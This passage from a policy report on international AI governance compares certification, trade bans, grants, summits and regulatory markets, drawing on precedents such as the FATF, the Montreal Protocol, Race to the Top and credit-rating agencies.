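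Some shipowners avoid the inspectors altogether. Since 2022, hundreds of ageing tankers have carried Russian oil under the flags of countries such as Gabon, or under false flags, mostly between ports outside the Paris system. Exclusion can divide a market if the excluded firms have enough customers of their own, and an uncertified AI developer might find such customers more easily than a tanker owner does.

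### The grey list and the banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a 65-person body in Paris according to Lawfare, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It certifies countries indirectly, by naming those that fail. About every ten years, experts compare a country's laws with 40 recommendations, visit to see whether officials apply them, and report to the member governments. Those governments decide whether to put the country on the grey list, for countries that have promised to correct serious weaknesses, or the blacklist, for the worst cases.

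Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks and investors treat a listed country as risky and restrict its access to capital, so its government passes the laws the FATF wants. IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, which would be a severe penalty.

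Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) questioned this explanation in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, and later evidence supports their doubts. With a more complete record of listings and newer statistical methods, listing has no significant correlation with cross-border bank liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank assistance. Banks explain that they have to consult dozens of lists that often conflict, and that they buy detailed reports on individual clients, so a country's place on one list adds little information.

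Governments still reform, perhaps because they expect financial harm whether or not it comes. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, compared with 36% in 2012. This is a simple comparison over time, and it mostly measures laws. Countries have done much worse on the 11 practical outcomes that the FATF also rates.

The IAIO's import bans would take effect directly through customs and trade laws, while the effect of the FATF's list depends on how banks interpret it. The bans would therefore be a more certain penalty, but member governments would have to vote for them and defend them to their own importers, whereas the FATF can leave the penalty to the market.

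### Trade limits in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used trade limits more successfully than any other environmental treaty. Its parties agreed to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members. They later agreed to ban exports of the chemicals to non-members, and imports from non-members of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Non-members were exempt if the parties found that they were complying anyway, so the bans depended partly on conduct, as they would under the IAIO, and not only on membership.

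Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and together they have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and air-conditioned cars, joined in 1992 and is a common example of a country that the trade limits helped persuade. But manufacturers had also found substitutes, and poorer countries had ten extra years to meet their obligations and, from 1991, a fund that paid their extra costs. It is difficult to separate the effect of the trade threat from the effect of the money.

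Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Steven Hoffman and others as evidence that agreements linked to trade work best. It found that treaties about trade and finance generally achieved their aims, and that enforcement was the only design feature likely to help treaties on other subjects. These findings are stronger evidence for having penalties than for choosing an import ban as the penalty.

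The chemicals were also easier to monitor than AI. In 2018, scientists measuring the atmosphere found that emissions of a banned gas were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. Inadequate testing of an AI model leaves no trace in the atmosphere, so an AI agreement would rely far more on regulators' records.

### Politics and great powers

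Governments can use a list against rivals. Pakistan was on the FATF's grey list from 2018 to 2022, and in 2021 India's foreign minister claimed credit for keeping it there. His claim gave Pakistan reason to doubt the process, though it doesn't prove that Pakistan's systems were adequate. Trager and colleagues want the IAIO's board to include technical experts, civil society and countries without frontier developers. A published formula, such as the one the Paris authorities use, would leave less room for bargaining. But a formula needs numbers, and judging whether a regulator can control an advanced model will involve some discretion.

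Powerful countries are harder to exclude. FATF evaluators rated the United States non-compliant with four of the 40 recommendations in 2016, including one on identifying the owners of companies. Its other ratings were good enough to keep it off the grey list, but a listing was hard to imagine anyway because so much of world finance depends on American banks. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine but never put it on a list, despite Ukraine's requests.

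The United States and China matter most for AI, and they would be the hardest countries to exclude. Members would be reluctant to give up American models, and China can sell elsewhere and is promoting its own international AI organisation. Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies, without China, is more likely than a universal one. Such a club could stop developers from moving to third countries with lax rules, but it would do little about the rivalry between the United States and China, where the lead *g* is probably largest. Trager and colleagues reply that the great powers share some interests, such as preventing global catastrophes and keeping dangerous models away from small groups that could threaten them.

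A certificate would also leave out military AI, so a country could hold a valid one while its army trained a dangerous model with no outside check. Trager and colleagues exclude military AI because they expect arms control to take longer. Schwab and colleagues note that AI laws often exempt defence and national security, and that governments frequently regulate those fields through unpublished documents, so outsiders can't tell whether any rules exist.

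### Hidden AI, open models and trade law

The proposed import ban covers goods whose supply chains include uncertified AI. A customs officer can't tell by looking at a car whether its designers used a model from an uncertified country. As possible solutions, Trager and colleagues point to forestry, where certifiers track wood from forest to shop, and to digital methods of recording where a file came from. The Montreal Protocol suggests that the problem is serious. Its parties considered banning goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a solvent, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. An AI ban would be more practical if it covered only models, software and online services that companies sell directly.

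Even that ban would miss many open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run. Border controls can't stop a file that thousands of people have already copied, and running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The members could bar companies from building products on uncertified models and licensed data centres from hosting them. That would deter a bank or a hospital and reduce what the developer earns, but a criminal with a few good chips could ignore the rules. Chip controls might stop an uncertified developer from training such a model, though only until the necessary computing power became cheap.

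Trade law can allow countries to exclude those that fail certification. Trager and colleagues argue that World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow restrictions that protect life, health or essential security, as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily or disguise protectionism. For example, in the 1990s the United States began banning shrimp from countries that it hadn't certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998, the WTO's appeal judges accepted the aim but ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, partly because it required other countries to use essentially the same methods as its own and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. The United States then agreed to certify programmes that were comparably effective and tried to negotiate with the complaining countries, and in 2001 the judges upheld the revised ban.

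An AI ban would therefore be more likely to survive a WTO challenge if members accepted different laws that achieved the same result and offered every country the same route to a certificate. A losing government could still avoid complying with the ruling by appealing, because the WTO's appeal body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019.

### One pass mark or several grades

A pass mark brings lagging countries up to the minimum but gives no country a reason to exceed it. In the earlier example, the country gains access to its export markets once it spends $160 million a year on regulation, and it gains nothing more by spending $200 million. Governments with weak regulators would also press for a low standard when the members write it, and governments with the strongest regulators might accept one to get more countries to join.

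Graded certificates could extend the incentive. The lowest grade might allow a country's companies to sell to members, the next might bring faster approval of chip exports, and the highest might oblige other members to accept its regulator's test results without repeating the tests. If the highest grade saved the country's companies $60 million a year in delays and duplicated tests, spending the extra $40 million would be worthwhile.

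The Paris lists work somewhat like this, since ships under white-listed flags face fewer inspections. But around 40 flags have been on the white list in recent years, more than on the other two lists combined, and a flag that qualifies easily has little to gain by improving further. The top grade therefore has to be difficult enough that even the leading countries might lose it.

Grades also create more boundaries to argue over, and assessors must be able to distinguish a good regulator from a very good one, which no existing AI index does reliably. Governments may also be tempted to give allies better grades than their regulation merits. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips. Eighteen close partners were in the top tier, most other countries were in the middle tier and faced limits, and China and Russia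 were in the bottom tier. The tiers mainly reflected alliances and security, not the quality of AI regulation. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

Members could also raise the requirements for certification on a schedule. The Montreal Protocol began with a plan to halve the use of the main chemicals it covered by the end of the 1990s. Its parties later agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, then moved the date up to 1996 for richer countries, as substitutes improved. An AI agreement could begin by requiring a safety framework and incident reports, then add independent audits after two years and unannounced tests after four. A country that built its audit system early would avoid a rush before the deadline, and its auditors could sell their services to countries that had waited.

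## Grants, summits and prestige as rewards for states

Governments have less reason to resist rewards than certification and exclusion, which threaten the trade of countries with weak institutions. A richer government can offer money for better institutions, leaders can praise one another for public pledges, and a country can gain status by being first or best. All of these add to *r*, the reward in the two-state game, but prestige may disappear when a government or its audience changes.

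### A contest for $4.35 billion

Race to the Top, a US education programme that President Obama announced in July 2009, is a well-documented example of a cash prize for better public policy. Congress had set aside $4.35 billion for it from about $100 billion in emergency education spending after the financial crisis. The Department of Education chose which policies to reward and how many states would win.

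The department scored each application out of 500 points. It assigned 138 points to policies on teachers and school leaders, 125 to the state's overall plan and its capacity to carry it out, and 70 to academic standards and tests. The remaining 167 covered data systems, failing schools, funding, charter schools and science teaching.

Forty states and the District of Columbia entered the first round of Race to the Top, and only two won. Tennessee received about $500 million, or 10% of its annual school spending, and Delaware received about $120 million, or 5.7%. Ten applicants won between $75 million and $700 million in the second round. In the third, seven of the losing finalists received $17 million to $43 million each. A winner could draw 12.5% of its grant immediately and the rest after the US Department of Education approved a detailed plan.

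Howell (2015), in *Results of President Obama's Race to the Top*, compared state policymaking before and after the contest. States enacted about 10% of the policies it rewarded between 2001 and 2008, and 68% between 2009 and 2014. By 2014, winners had adopted 88% on average, losing applicants 68%, and the four states that never applied 56%. The three groups had been almost indistinguishable before the contest.

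Much of the change therefore cost the federal government nothing. Illinois passed a law on evaluating teachers before it submitted its first application, but won only in the third round. California changed several laws and kept the changes, though it never won a grant. Alaska didn't apply, but in 2012 it decided to base part of teachers' evaluations on test results. Its governor pointed out that nearly 20 states already gave such results more weight, and said he wanted Alaska to lead and "not bring up the rear".

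Howell acknowledges that no single test proves the contest caused these changes. Every state could enter, so there was no unaffected group for comparison, and the recession had left states short of money. As a check, he tracked three similar policies that earned no points. Winning states were also more likely to adopt these, but the link was less than half as strong as for the rewarded policies. In a survey of state legislators, about a third said the contest had a "massive" or "big" impact on education policy in their state, and 19% said it had none.

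Dragoset, Thomas and colleagues were more sceptical in the official evaluation, *Race to the Top* (2016), concluding that it was unclear whether the grants had influenced state policy. They interviewed education officials in every state. Winners from the first two rounds reported using more of the promoted policies than states without grants in four of six areas. In standards and assessments, for example, winners reported using 72% of the policies, compared with 46% in states without grants. But winners had already been ahead in some areas before they received any money, and the change over time did not differ significantly between the groups.

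The two studies conflict less than they seem to. If the contest also led losing states and non-applicants to change their policies, as Howell believes, comparing winners with all other states will miss much of its effect. The same pattern would appear if something other than the contest had influenced all the states at once. Howell's record of enacted policies is better evidence than officials' own accounts of what they were doing, but neither study can rule out this second explanation.

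Neither study shows that pupils learned more. Dragoset and colleagues found that trends in test scores were consistent with a positive effect, a negative effect or none. The competition also rewarded promises that were hard to keep. Hawaii rose from 22nd place in the first round to third in the second and won $75 million. In December 2011 the department declared its grant "high-risk" because the state had fallen behind on its plan.

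### Gifts for a summit

A summit costs less than a grant programme because the reward is the attention of other leaders. President Obama used summits to reduce the risk of terrorists obtaining nuclear material. Governments had treated the security of this material as each country's own business, and no binding international rules or inspections ensured that countries guarded it well. Fifty-three countries took part in four Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016, in Washington, Seoul, The Hague and Washington again.

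The organisers expected each leader to bring a specific pledge, called a house gift. A country might promise to give up its highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb, or to invite foreign experts to review its security. Groups of countries could also make a joint pledge, called a gift basket. This meant that the participants did not all have to agree on every improvement. By contrast, the consensus declaration from a 2013 International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) conference of 125 countries contained no specific commitments (Roth, 2024, *Recalibrating the Path to Nuclear Security*).

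*The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) counts more than 935 commitments, an average of 18 per country. Nearly three dozen countries passed new laws or updated their regulations, and at least eight eliminated their stocks of weapons-usable material. The number of countries holding such material fell from more than 50 to 22, partly because of programmes that began long before the summits.

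It is harder to say how many pledges countries kept. The Obama administration's *Remarks With Prime Minister Mark Rutte of the Netherlands* (2016) says that countries had made about 260 specific commitments by the start of the last Nuclear Security Summit and had carried out three quarters of them. The administration was hosting the summit and had an interest in a high figure. A later count of 935 commitments is so much larger that the two counts probably used different definitions. The Arms Control Association's press release for the later count, *New Report Assesses the Impact of the Nuclear Security Summits*, even described the 935 commitments as actions that states had taken.

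The summits did set useful deadlines. One amendment was meant to extend a nuclear security treaty from material in international transit to material in storage and use, but it had lacked enough ratifications since 2005. Ratifications rose fivefold between 2009 and 2016, and several countries ratified it in the weeks before the last summit, which allowed it to take effect.

Progress slowed after the summits ended. Laura Holgate, who had led the American preparations for them, wrote in 2018 that working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten their leaders' pledges. Roth reports that a group of officials set up to continue the work struggled to find new leadership, and that India never held a related summit it had promised for 2018. In 2014, 35 countries pledged to follow IAEA security recommendations and accept regular reviews, but Roth thinks many such commitments have faded. At the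 IAEA's 2024 conference, governments failed for the first time to agree on a joint statement, after Iran objected to wording about gender diversity.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which publishes an index of nuclear security, recorded the same decline. Its 2020 edition found that improvement had slowed significantly, and Neakrase, who worked at NTI, linked the slowdown to the end of the summits. In the next edition, NTI (2023) found that 11 of the 22 countries with weapons-usable material were doing less to reassure others about their security. NTI's *Russia and United States Retreat from Nuclear Security* (2026) reported that 12 countries were doing more on nuclear security while the two largest nuclear powers were doing less.

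The end of the summits can't explain all of this. Cooperation between Russia and the United States was already collapsing before the last summit, the pandemic suspended reviews, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine divided the countries involved. Still, the achievements that lasted best were those that needed little further attention, such as removing uranium from a country, which isn't reversed when a new president loses interest. A pledge to create an AI safety institute is much easier to undo, because the institute needs money, staff and access to models every year.

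### How AI safety institutes spread

Britain launched the first AI safety institute around the Bletchley summit in November 2023, expanding a taskforce it had set up earlier that year with £100 million. On the summit's first day, Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American institute in a speech in London. More institutes followed over the next two years. The table lists five institutes whose early budgets were public.

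| Country | Announced or opened | Original task | Early budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | Test advanced models and study their risks | £100 million, including the earlier taskforce |
| United States | November 2023 | Develop tests and voluntary guidelines | Up to $10 million for 2024 |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Research ways of testing AI and making it safer | S$50 million for the existing centre that became the institute |
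| Canada | November 2024 | Fund research and advise government | C$50 million over five years |
| Australia | November 2025 | Test models and advise regulators | A$29.9 million |

Britain's institute remained unusually large, with about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Canada's had C$10 million a year, less than a tenth as much. The European Union's AI Office had more than 125 staff, but many worked on applying the AI Act or promoting the use of AI. Japan placed its institute in a government technology agency in February 2024, and South Korea placed its own in a state research laboratory that November. France linked existing agencies without creating a new legal body, and India chose a network of universities and other partners.

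Few of the countries that later founded institutes tried to match Britain's budget or outdo its tests, which suggests they were not competing to be best. Prestige may have influenced Britain and the United States, since Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had promised the world's first institute days before Harris announced America's. But the American standards agency that housed the new institute had been working on AI risks for some time, so the United States might have created something similar anyway.

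Copying better explains the later spread of institutes. New institutes had similar names and tasks, and governments often announced them around international meetings. Singapore named its institute during the Seoul summit of May 2024. Canada opened its institute eight days before the first meeting of the institutes' international network, and South Korea opened its own six days after the meeting. India and France announced theirs less than two weeks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Like the house gifts, a new institute gave a minister something to present. Even a small institute also gave its country a place in discussions about how to test frontier AI.

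Governments began coordinating soon after the first institutes opened. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to work together, and later that year they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU said they would build a network of institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the EU as members.

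The network ran joint tests to try to agree on methods. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model on general knowledge, hallucination and performance in several languages. A later exercise covered two models in ten languages and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. Another tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. None of these exercises ranked the institutes, and the institutes shared prompts and methods that serious rivals might have kept private.

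AI safety institutes spread mainly because governments copied Britain and the United States and then found it useful to work together. This may have worked better than a contest would have, because a small country can use another's tests instead of inventing its own. But copying gives a government little reason to build more than a modest version of the original.

### How long prestige lasts

The international AI summits initially focused on safety, but by the Paris summit investment had become a main attraction. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. In Seoul, governments added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, and 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In Paris, at what the French government called the AI Action Summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion in planned AI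 spending in France. About 60 countries signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused, Britain partly because it thought the text contained too little on national security.

India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, emphasised development and wider access to AI. The Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani presented investment plans worth more than $200 billion in total. More than 80 countries, including the United States, endorsed a declaration of voluntary aims. A host gains prestige from high attendance and many signatures, which are easier to get for investment and access than for restrictions on dangerous models. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

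Britain's AI Safety Institute survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in July 2024, but ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit. They said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Much of the institute's technical work continued after the change.

The American institute changed more abruptly. Its first director left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office, and none of its staff joined the American delegation to Paris. In June, the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Besides testing models for security risks, the centre was now supposed to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) describes how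 the institutes' work narrowed to cybersecurity and alignment, meaning whether AI systems act as their creators intend, and notes that China established a counterpart to the institutes in 2025.

In December 2025, the institutes' network also dropped "safety" from its name, although some governments had founded their institutes to be seen as leaders in AI safety. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

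However, the testing lasted longer than the name, as CAISI's new agreements with developers and the extra British funding in 2026 showed. Officials' need for people who understood the newest models seems to have protected the institutes more than international admiration did. Prestige can help to start an institution, but it depends on other leaders continuing to value the same thing. An institution will probably last longer if security agencies, hospitals or banks in its own country rely on it.

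Future summits could still borrow more from the nuclear ones. The AI declarations mostly contain shared principles, which a country can endorse without assigning anyone a task. A country's house gift for Geneva might be a pledge to introduce, by a set date, a law giving its national institute access to models, with a named minister responsible. Someone other than the host could then compile a list of which countries had kept their pledges, to be published at the next summit.

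### What an AI grant would have to score

No government has yet run a contest like Race to the Top for AI safety institutions. In the United States, a grant for stronger rules would have to outweigh the Trump administration's threat to withhold federal funds from states with strict AI laws. Internationally, $1 billion could fund more than 25 institutes for five years if each spent as much as Canada's.

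Scoring countries on their laws and strategy papers would encourage cosmetic compliance, as it would in rankings, so most of the points should go to performance in live tests. Some points would still have to go to plans, because a country starting from nothing can't pass a live test before it has hired anyone.

Rewards should depend on improvement as well as the final level. Otherwise, Britain could win for work it has already paid for, while a country that had just hired its first ten testers received nothing. The education contest may have had the same fault, since its winners were already ahead in some areas. Several winners and repeated rounds would keep weaker countries involved, as they kept Illinois involved.

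The scoring should also protect existing cooperation, because institutes that compete for money may stop sharing tests that could help a rival. Race to the Top addressed a similar problem by giving points to states that wrote common academic standards with other states. An AI fund could likewise give points to institutes whose tools other countries use. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want more countries to have access to evaluation tools, methods and case studies, and these points would give the leading institutes a reason to share them.

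Finally, the fund would have to reward institutions for lasting. A country that wins $40 million, for example, could receive $5 million when it signs the agreement, the same 12.5% that American states could draw at once, and $15 million when its institute passes a first practical test. The other $20 million could arrive in four equal yearly payments, each after a new test. A government that closed the institute after two of those payments would give up $10 million. Because that is a small sum in most national budgets, the contest should also give points for a legal mandate that a new minister can't cancel alone.

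## Competition among private regulators

A grant can fund a government safety institution, but the government still has to hire people who can examine advanced AI, and AI companies usually pay them more. A regulatory market would get the money to hire them from the companies instead. Licensed private regulators would compete for AI companies as clients, and the government would set the outcomes the regulators must achieve.

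*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed the idea for AI, and *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) extended it to frontier models. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI when the first paper appeared and later co-founded Anthropic, which would have to buy this kind of oversight under the proposal.

### What each party does

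Hadfield and Clark start from two weaknesses of existing regulation. Governments are slow and short of technical staff, so they often leave the details to private standards bodies. Engineers employed by the companies that will use the standards do most of this work, and voters have no say, even on political questions such as what counts as unfair discrimination. The resulting standards can also be vague. Under the main international standard for managing AI, a company sets objectives such as fairness and decides for itself what they mean in technical terms.

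In a regulatory market, the government decides what regulation must achieve and private regulators work out how to achieve it. Every AI company in the field must hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch later. The regulator can write rules, demand data, test models and fine its clients. The government checks whether those clients achieve the required outcome and can suspend or withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients don't.

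Regulators compete on price and on how little their methods slow a client down. They aren't supposed to compete on how much safety they deliver, because the licence fixes that. The basic design is therefore meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it doesn't encourage competition to exceed the requirement. Clark and Hadfield suggest some rewards for exceeding it, such as good publicity or a period of exclusive access to part of the market.

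### One limit, from law to licence

Clark and Hadfield's main example is the commercial drone. A drone uses an image model to recognise what is in front of it, and an attacker can fool the model with changes too small for a person to notice. The share of attacks that succeed is a measurable outcome, and the invented figures below show how a government could regulate it.

In a hypothetical example, the government rules that no more than 1% of attacks on an AI model may succeed, and two firms apply for licences as regulators. Regulator A keeps a secret collection of attacks and tries them on each client's model before release. Regulator B trains its clients' models to resist attacks and checks the models mathematically. Both show test results below 1%, and both get a licence.

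A delivery company has to hire one of two private regulators, A or B. A charges $200,000 a year and B charges $120,000, though B's training makes the drones slightly worse at finding a landing spot. The company chooses B. A now has a reason to cut its price or invent a cheaper test, and B has a reason to develop training that impairs the drones less.

A year later, officials launch 1,000 attacks on drones belonging to each regulator's clients. If the true success rate were 1%, about 10 attacks would succeed on average, and more than 20 would succeed in fewer than one audit in 500. The attacks fool the drones of A's clients 8 times and those of B's clients 31 times, so B has almost certainly failed. The government bars B from taking new clients and gives it six months to improve. If it doesn't, B loses its licence and has to give its test results to A so that clients can move easily. But A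 would then have no competitor, and a government that foresaw this might hesitate to act against B.

Some chatbot behaviour is just as easy to count. A Chinese standard described by Hadfield and Clark requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The worst dangers of frontier AI can't be handled this way, because nobody can set an acceptable rate of biological attacks and wait a year to measure it. Hadfield and Clark would instead ask a government panel to judge whether a regulator's tests justify "high confidence" that a model wouldn't help terrorists make certain toxins. The panel would make this requirement more precise as it learned. This is a sensible way to begin, but the government would need to hire scarce experts, which the system was meant to avoid. A poor regulator could also look adequate for years because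 no attack had happened.

### Several countries, the same regulators

Jurisdictional certification requires countries to agree on a common standard, but in a regulatory market they only need to license some of the same private regulators. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators that check whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups of people. In their example, Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates each set their own targets and license the regulators whose methods they trust.

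| Regulators | Method | Canada | Japan | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Check the data used in training | Licensed | Licensed | Not licensed |
| 4, 5 and 6 | Run statistical tests on results | Licensed | Licensed | Licensed |
| 7 | Ask panels of people to judge test cases | Licensed | Not licensed | Licensed |

A company that hires regulator 4 can sell in all three countries, although it may have to meet a different target in each. A company that hires regulator 7 has to pay for another regulator if it wants to sell in Japan. A poorer country could rely on a richer country's checks on regulators, but if too many governments did this, nobody would supervise the regulators properly.

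Medical devices provide a partial precedent. In 1992, a group of regulators from rich countries began trying to agree on a uniform system, but it disbanded in 2011 without success. Its successor lets a manufacturer hire one private auditor to check its compliance with the rules of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. Officials sit in on some of the audits. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, according to Clark and Hadfield. Manufacturers evidently like having a single audit, but we can't tell from those numbers whether the devices became safer. The five governments still write detailed rules, which a full regulatory market would leave to private regulators.

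Hadfield and Clark hope that even the United States and China could take part, since neither would have to accept the other's standards. But each would probably worry that a regulator working in both countries could pass one side's secrets to the other.

### Shopping for a lenient regulator

The main danger is that companies will choose the least demanding regulator. A regulator that finds too many faults can lose the client that pays for its work, and each loss matters more when there are few clients. If three regulators shared six frontier developers equally, losing one client would halve a regulator's income. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition would be hard to sustain where only two or three companies develop a type of AI.

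Their chief defence is the government's own testing, backed by a credible threat to withdraw licences. They would also require regulators to be independent of their clients and might cap each regulator's share of the market. Rivals would have a reason to report a regulator that cheated. Supervision might be easier than it is now, because a government could watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. A regulator licensed in many countries would also have more to lose from a scandal.

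Easy switching between regulators keeps prices down, but it also lets a company leave a regulator because it is strict. Switching is too hard in British legal services, where a 2007 law put several approved regulators under one supervisory board. A solicitor can't easily move to the barristers' regulator without retraining, so the regulators barely compete, and Clark and Hadfield found little innovation in how they work.

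Governments may also save money on supervision once they have delegated the work. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' employees do some of its safety checks. In 2014, one of its inspectors was responsible for nearly 400 such employees and reviewed the work of nine. A regulatory market would not let people check their own employers, but governments would still need to supervise the independent regulators.

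### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors originally paid for the ratings. From the 1930s, American regulators used the ratings to decide which bonds a bank could hold. In the 1970s, the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. An issuer could then approach several agencies and pay the one whose rating it preferred.

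Credit rating agencies gave their highest rating to thousands of securities based on risky mortgages. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave that rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

More competition seems to have made credit ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied what happened as Fitch, a smaller agency, took market share from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. The two larger agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less reliably. Clark and Hadfield cite a later study by Baghai and Becker in which Standard & Poor's lost business after making errors and recovered by rating more generously than its competitors.

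Clark and Hadfield blame weak supervision for the failures of credit rating agencies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved the agencies without overseeing their work and protected them from some lawsuits. In 2006, Congress gave the SEC more power but forbade it to regulate the agencies' methods. Removing an agency's approval was also difficult because so many financial rules relied on its ratings.

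This explanation is persuasive, but the worry about AI remains. Mortgage defaults are easy to count, but the warning still came too late, because risky mortgages can perform well for years and then fail together. Supervisors who rely on outcomes could also recognize a dangerous model too late.

Another remedy is to stop issuers from choosing the agency that rates them. In May 2010, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a board assign agencies to rate certain new securities. The final law only ordered a study of the idea, and the SEC never adopted it.

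### Random auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat tested a similar idea on pollution. It already required many factories to hire private auditors, who measured emissions and reported them to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers and the regulator ran at 473 plants. They randomly selected 233 plants for a new auditing system and left the others under the old one. In the new system, each plant had a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a common pool. Engineers remeasured some emissions to check the auditors' figures. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

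Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true share was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement in reporting didn't depend on finding more honest people.

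The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the new fee or the repeat measurements. Measuring smoke twice also costs much less than testing a frontier model twice. The experiment is still the best field evidence on how to stop private auditors from pleasing the companies they audit, and Gujarat adopted random assignment more widely in 2015.

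The result poses a problem for the theory of regulatory markets, because the new system stopped factories from choosing their auditors, which ended the auditors' competition for clients. A government could keep some competition by assigning AI companies to regulators at random and giving more companies to the regulators whose findings were most often confirmed by repeat tests, so that regulators would compete on accuracy. Companies could no longer choose the cheapest or least disruptive method, so the government would have to control prices another way, perhaps by inviting bids for the work.

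### When a bounty backfires

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) found in *Both Eyes Open* that paying private regulators for every unsafe company they catch can fail to make them stricter. In their model, AI companies race one another, and companies and regulators each tend to copy the highest earners in their own group. A regulator can pay for thorough checks or save money with lax ones. A company can be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when its regulator is thorough.

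Paying regulators a bounty for catching unsafe companies fails because some companies adapt to their regulator. These companies behave safely under a thorough regulator, who then catches nobody and earns no bounty. Thorough regulators therefore lose money and become rarer, and the companies become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the payment when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught.

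Suppose the payment is 10 and thorough checks cost 3 more than lax ones. With a bounty, a thorough regulator of an adaptable company catches nothing and ends up with −3, while a lax one gets 0. With payment by default, the thorough regulator gets 7. The lax one gets 10 if nobody notices its client's unsafe behaviour, but averages 6 if the government discovers 40% of such cases. The government has to discover more than 30% for thorough checks to be more profitable. These numbers are illustrative, and the model has not been compared with real regulators.

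Alalawi and colleagues were more hopeful about bounties, probably because developers in their model don't adjust their behaviour to each regulator's effort. *Both Eyes Open* assumes that developers do adjust, which seems more realistic for a regulatory market, because AI companies would work closely with a private regulator for months and would soon learn how carefully it checked them.

### What California enacted

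On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on private AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register for all auditors who check compliance with California's AI rules. The table lists both laws beside the system that Hadfield and Clark proposed.

| | Regulatory market | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must AI companies hire one of these bodies? | Yes | No | No |
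| What must the body show? | That its clients achieve set outcomes | Expertise, sound methods and independence | Its methods and qualifications |
| Can it fine a company? | Yes | No | No |
| How does the state check its work? | Tests its clients' results | Reads annual reports and can end the designation | Can investigate complaints and remove it from the register |
| When must the state be ready? | | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

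SB 813 calls the experts "independent verification organizations". GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to write the criteria for choosing them, with advice from groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An AI company may pay its auditor at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rule prevents a bonus for a favourable report, but it still lets the company switch auditors the next year, which was also the problem with Gujarat's old system.

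The law sets no maximum level for any danger. The agency must consider ending an auditor's designation for poor practice, false statements, conflicts of interest, bad records or weak cybersecurity. It might use a clause on competence against an auditor that followed every procedure and still approved a dangerous model, but nothing requires it to test the models to find out whether they are dangerous.

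SB 813 also explicitly states that no company has to hire an auditor, and its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary. The main legal incentive to hire one is small. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, a court can consider an audit, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

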